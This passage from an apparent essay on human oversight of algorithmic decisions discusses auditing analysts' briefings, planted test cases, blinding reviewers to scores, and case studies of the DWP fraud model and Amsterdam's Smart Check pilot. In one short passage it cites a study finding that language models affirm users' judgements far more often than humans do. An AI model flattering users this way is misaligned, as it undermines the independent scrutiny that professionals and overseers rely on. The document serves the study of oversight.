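A mandate can be too strict. The Dutch managers ignored the complete lists they first received, and requiring an analyst to copy out everything would produce the same lists again. In Nevada, the charge nurse treated a sepsis protocol as an order and dismissed Hart's objection. The analyst therefore needs a marked space to write that he thinks the model is wrong, and the manager needs a link to the full output instead of having it on the first page.

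### An audit of 50 decisions

An agency that never logged its analyst's changes can still measure them if it kept the model's outputs. The auditor draws 50 of the 1,000 referrals at random from those outputs, because drawing from the briefings would miss any referral the analyst never passed on.

For each referral, the auditor compares the original output with the briefing and records any selection, unmarked annotation or substitution. Substitution is the most serious, followed by unmarked annotation and then selection. If a briefing contains more than one type of change, the auditor classifies it by the most serious.

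The auditor then asks the manager which parts of each briefing she thinks came from the model. Finally, a few weeks after her original decision, she decides the case again with the output beside the briefing and no reminder of what she chose before. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the analyst did | Briefings | Manager recognised the change | She decides differently with the output |
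|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the output on unchanged | 18 | – | 1 |
| Selection | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Unmarked annotation | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Substitution | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 3 | 14 |

In the 18 cases with unchanged briefings, the reviewer learned nothing new from the output but still reversed one decision, or about 6%. If she was equally inconsistent in the other 32 cases, she would have reversed about two of those decisions anyway. She reversed 13, so the analyst's changes probably determined about 11 of the 50 decisions.

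This result would show that the manager lacks real control over roughly a fifth of her caseload. In those cases she would have decided differently if she had seen the model's output, and she hardly ever knew that anything had changed. The sample is small, and 11 in 50 is compatible with a true share of about 12% to 36%, but even 12% would be more than 100 families in 1,000.

The number of changes alone wouldn't establish this. If she had recognised all 32 and stood by her decisions, the analyst would have been an adviser whose habits she understood. The agency should also decide what counts as failure before the auditor starts, because its directors will be tempted to excuse whatever number the auditor reports.

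If the auditor finds no substitutions in 50 briefings, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Even accurate briefings wouldn't show that Paul controls the decisions, because he signs without reading them. The audit also measures control rather than accuracy, so some of the reversed decisions may be worse than the originals because the analyst was right. At 45 minutes a case, one person could compare the documents in about a week, and the manager would need some more hours to decide the cases again.

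### Judging the case before seeing the output

The third premise is that the reviewer can tell when the output is wrong. One proposed remedy is to have her record her own decision before she sees the recommendation, so she can compare the two. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with algorithms. Later evidence is less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, deciding first did not reliably protect physicians against a failing aid, and the Douglas County teams who settled on an assessment first mostly explained the score away.

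Even so, the method leaves a useful record. Suppose the manager judges 100 cases before seeing the output, and the output differs from her judgment in 20. If she never changes her mind, she isn't using the output. If she changes it all 20 times, she is following the output whatever she thinks. If she changes it 8 times, the agency can check whether she chose the right 8. This record would distinguish Ruth from Paul, which an override rate can't do.

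The method works only if the reviewer forms her first judgement from the family's file. If she formed it from the analyst's briefing, she would be comparing the model with the analyst, not with her own view of the case. At half an hour a file, doing this for one referral in ten would take 50 hours and would still show whether she can judge a case without help.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, instead proposes that decision-makers commit in advance to deferring to the AI. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow advice least when they would gain most from it. This is a serious objection to relying on people's judgment about when to override the AI. It is strongest when the reviewer has no information that the model lacks, but the reviewers in Grimon and Mills's trial did have such information. Deferring is also riskier when an intermediary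 writes the briefing, because a manager who commits to following the briefing is deferring to the analyst who wrote it.

### Planted cases and random cases

The fourth premise, that the reviewer keeps catching errors, is hard to check from outcomes because they arrive slowly or never. The agency can instead test this by planting cases whose answers it already knows. It takes old referrals, changes the names and details, attaches a wrong recommendation to some, and puts them all in the manager's queue.

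Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors in her first year. In her fifth year, the agency plants 20 more and treats 12 or fewer catches as a warning sign. If her rate is still 80%, the chance of a false alarm is only 3%. If it has dropped to 50%, the test has an 87% chance of detecting the decline. She can also learn the right answer to each planted case soon after deciding it, which is rarely possible with real cases. Berger and colleagues' comparison of experiments suggests that such feedback may help people use a model well, at least when they also see explanations.

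The heart-sound trial indirectly supports using planted cases. The researchers knew every correct diagnosis, so they could see how much physicians were following a failing aid, which their trust ratings barely showed.

Planted cases fail if the manager can recognise them, and old cases with known outcomes may be unusually clear-cut. The agency also has to make sure that nobody acts on the planted cases, and to decide whom it is testing. A wrong briefing tests only the manager. A wrong output planted before the analyst sees it tests both of them, and if the analyst catches the error, the agency learns nothing about the manager.

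Giving reviewers some random unflagged cases can show them what the model misses, which they never find out if they see only flagged cases. The DWP does this by mixing a random control group in with the flagged requests, without telling staff which requests are from that group.

Hiding the score from reviewers also makes their decisions a fairer test of the model. In an assessment covering the year to March 2025, the DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected both groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. It also referred some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department decided to retrain the model. If staff had seen the scores, they might have rejected more of those requests, making the model look better than it was.

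This measure has its own faults. The DWP counts a referral as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment, so a bias that staff share with the model would look like accuracy. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the DWP could test, because too few of the claimants referred as high risk had answered its equality questions. Staff can also guess that a request is suspicious if random ones are rare. Blinding also prevents reviewers from using the score to make a better decision, though an agency could avoid most of that loss by hiding the output in only a sample of cases.

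Checking randomly chosen cases can reveal a decline in the model that would be missed by checking only flagged ones. In the earlier example of a model that deteriorated while its precision stayed at 60%, the share of unflagged families who would come to harm rose from 50 in 750 (6.7%) to 100 in 833 (12%). With the same limits on error as before, the agency would need to know the outcomes of about 165 randomly chosen unflagged families to detect this rise. If it sent an investigator to each, roughly 150 of the visits would disturb a family unnecessarily. It could start by phoning each family's health visitor instead, although her answers would sometimes be wrong.

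### Time, and protection for people who disagree

A manager who has no time to open a file, or who would be punished for an override, has only a formal right to disagree. Time and protection from punishment are therefore relevant to both the first and third premises.

Automation doesn't necessarily free up time for checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that people expected AI to reduce its overseers' workload, but earlier research found that the work became denser and more intense. One likely reason is that software handles the easy cases and leaves people the hard ones. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, as the 1% target at naviHealth may have done.

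Organisations may have to pay more to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. For example, if checking a file takes half an hour and the model is wrong in 15% of cases, a thorough manager finds an error about every three hours. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, she finds one every 50 hours. She may reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere, and an employer who pays her per error found would have to pay about 15 times as much for each to keep her hourly pay the same.

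Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, which Green lists among the mechanisms researchers should evaluate. The requirement creates a record and may stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easiest way to clear a queue. An agency could reduce this incentive to agree by asking for written reasons in a random sample of agreements too. It could judge a manager by whether she looked at the available evidence, because if she is judged by whether the child later came to harm, she will learn to investigate every flag.

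The evidence for protecting reviewers who disagree with the score is mostly indirect. Grimon and Mills's trial let teams ignore the score without consequences, but didn't compare them with teams who faced consequences for ignoring it. Protection can also protect a careless reviewer, so it works best alongside planted cases, which would show whether her disagreements have any basis.

### Layers of oversight and the people around them

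The remedies so far have concerned one manager and one analyst, but Gaube and colleagues describe oversight for a whole organisation. They separate a *task layer*, which contains the AI, its users and the rules they work under, from an *oversight layer*, whose members monitor the task and intervene when necessary.

They divide oversight further by what the overseers can see and change. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight covers many cases together and can lead to retraining the model or redesigning the work. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In one of their examples, software scores recorded job interviews and may mark down applicants whose speech it transcribes badly. A hiring manager gets a warning that one applicant's recording has poor sound and can assess that person without the score. A technician monitors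 score differences between groups, which the hiring manager couldn't see from one interview, and a compliance officer judges whether a difference amounts to unfair treatment.

An agency could treat the analyst as an overseer or as part of the task layer. Putting him in the task layer is safer, because somebody then has the job of monitoring his briefings along with the model. If he counts as an overseer, his changes to the output look like part of the safeguard, which is how the Dutch police presented the work of their information hubs.

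Gaube and colleagues also supply a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such a risk before launch is useful, but team members worked through these cases only on paper, so the results don't show that the framework reduces harm.

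Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, puts less weight on roles and more on relationships. In this relational theory of oversight, professional expertise develops through dealings with other people, so a professional's ability to oversee an AI depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people the decisions affect. Banks fears that an AI's apparent certainty will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did.

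The theory fits the Dutch police station well. The intelligence officers there rarely met the data scientists and couldn't get their corrections accepted. Regular meetings might have fixed that, but a better screen wouldn't have. Contact with the people affected could also help. Nadia might have learned from a short call to the family that the grandmother had moved in, regardless of what the analyst left out.

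Banks's essay draws on existing research and doesn't test whether closer relationships lead to fewer errors. Closer relationships can also suppress disagreement. The police commander who overruled his patrol officers did so because he trusted the intelligence department. A manager who has lunch with her analyst every day may understand his briefings better but find it awkward to audit him.

### Justifying a system before using it

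Green would have agencies publicly address whether they should use the algorithm at all, a process he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency should rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

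The agency must also show that people can oversee the system as planned. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the professionals who will use the system, and continued monitoring after launch. If an agency has an analyst, those tests would have to include him, because the agency would learn little about managers who read briefings by testing managers who read raw scores.

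Finally, the public or an elected body reviews the case and approves or rejects it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. These steps stop an agency from assuming that a manager can spot errors, and they make the leaders who chose the system answer for that choice, though they don't make the manager better at spotting errors.

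Amsterdam tried something similar with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an early version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers adjusted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while a caseworker reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than the caseworkers at picking the right ones. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The alderman in charge stopped the pilot that November.

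The city gives a more favorable account of the model on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination, and it acted on that before using the model more widely. It learned this from the side-by-side comparison, which a rule requiring a human decision would not have produced.

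Public review was less effective. In March 2022, a council of citizens and representatives of interest groups advised the city to stop. The developers removed some variables in response but carried on. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, so they reviewed it after the fact. Green wants approval to come first.

The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of the €2.4 million a year it had hoped to save, though one council member asked what else the money could have paid for. When the pilot ended, the city returned to its caseworker process, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. A public justification should therefore cover the existing process too. Otherwise, an agency may reject a flawed model in favour of a human process that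 is no better.

### Checking each case or checking the system

Unlike an annual audit, case-by-case review can protect a particular family before it is harmed, but it takes time. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, and want the amount of review to match the risk. At the DWP, legitimate requests sent to staff take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. That delay is modest, but the applicants have asked for money because they can't wait for their first payment.

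The returns can also be modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's top official wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request, before subtracting the cost of reviewing the requests that staff approved.

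Institutional oversight is better at finding faults that no single case reveals. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal DWP analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Staff had been making the final decision on every referred request, but they couldn't correct an imbalance in the selection of requests sent to them. An agency needs someone to look at the whole set of referrals, and it may also need a reviewer for each case if the reviewer has evidence that the model lacks.

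Adding more people to the chain can reduce the reviewer's control. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes the steps planned for Amsterdam's pilot. After the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it deserved investigation, another would investigate and give an opinion, and an employee in a different department would make the final decision. The city described this as meaningful human intervention. The investigator would add evidence, but the last employee would depend on what the earlier ones passed on. If each of two intermediaries passes on nine in ten of the facts that matter, the decision-maker receives 81% of them. With a third intermediary, the figure falls to 73%. The agency can limit this loss by having every checker work from the original output and file, and add notes without rewriting earlier material.

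Directors and ministers depend on summaries too. The DWP's fairness assessment opens by stating that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact". Further down, it reports that for some age groups the model isn't working as well as the department would expect. The opening mentions that the department will retrain the model, but a minister who read only that far would not learn which claimants the model had referred too often.
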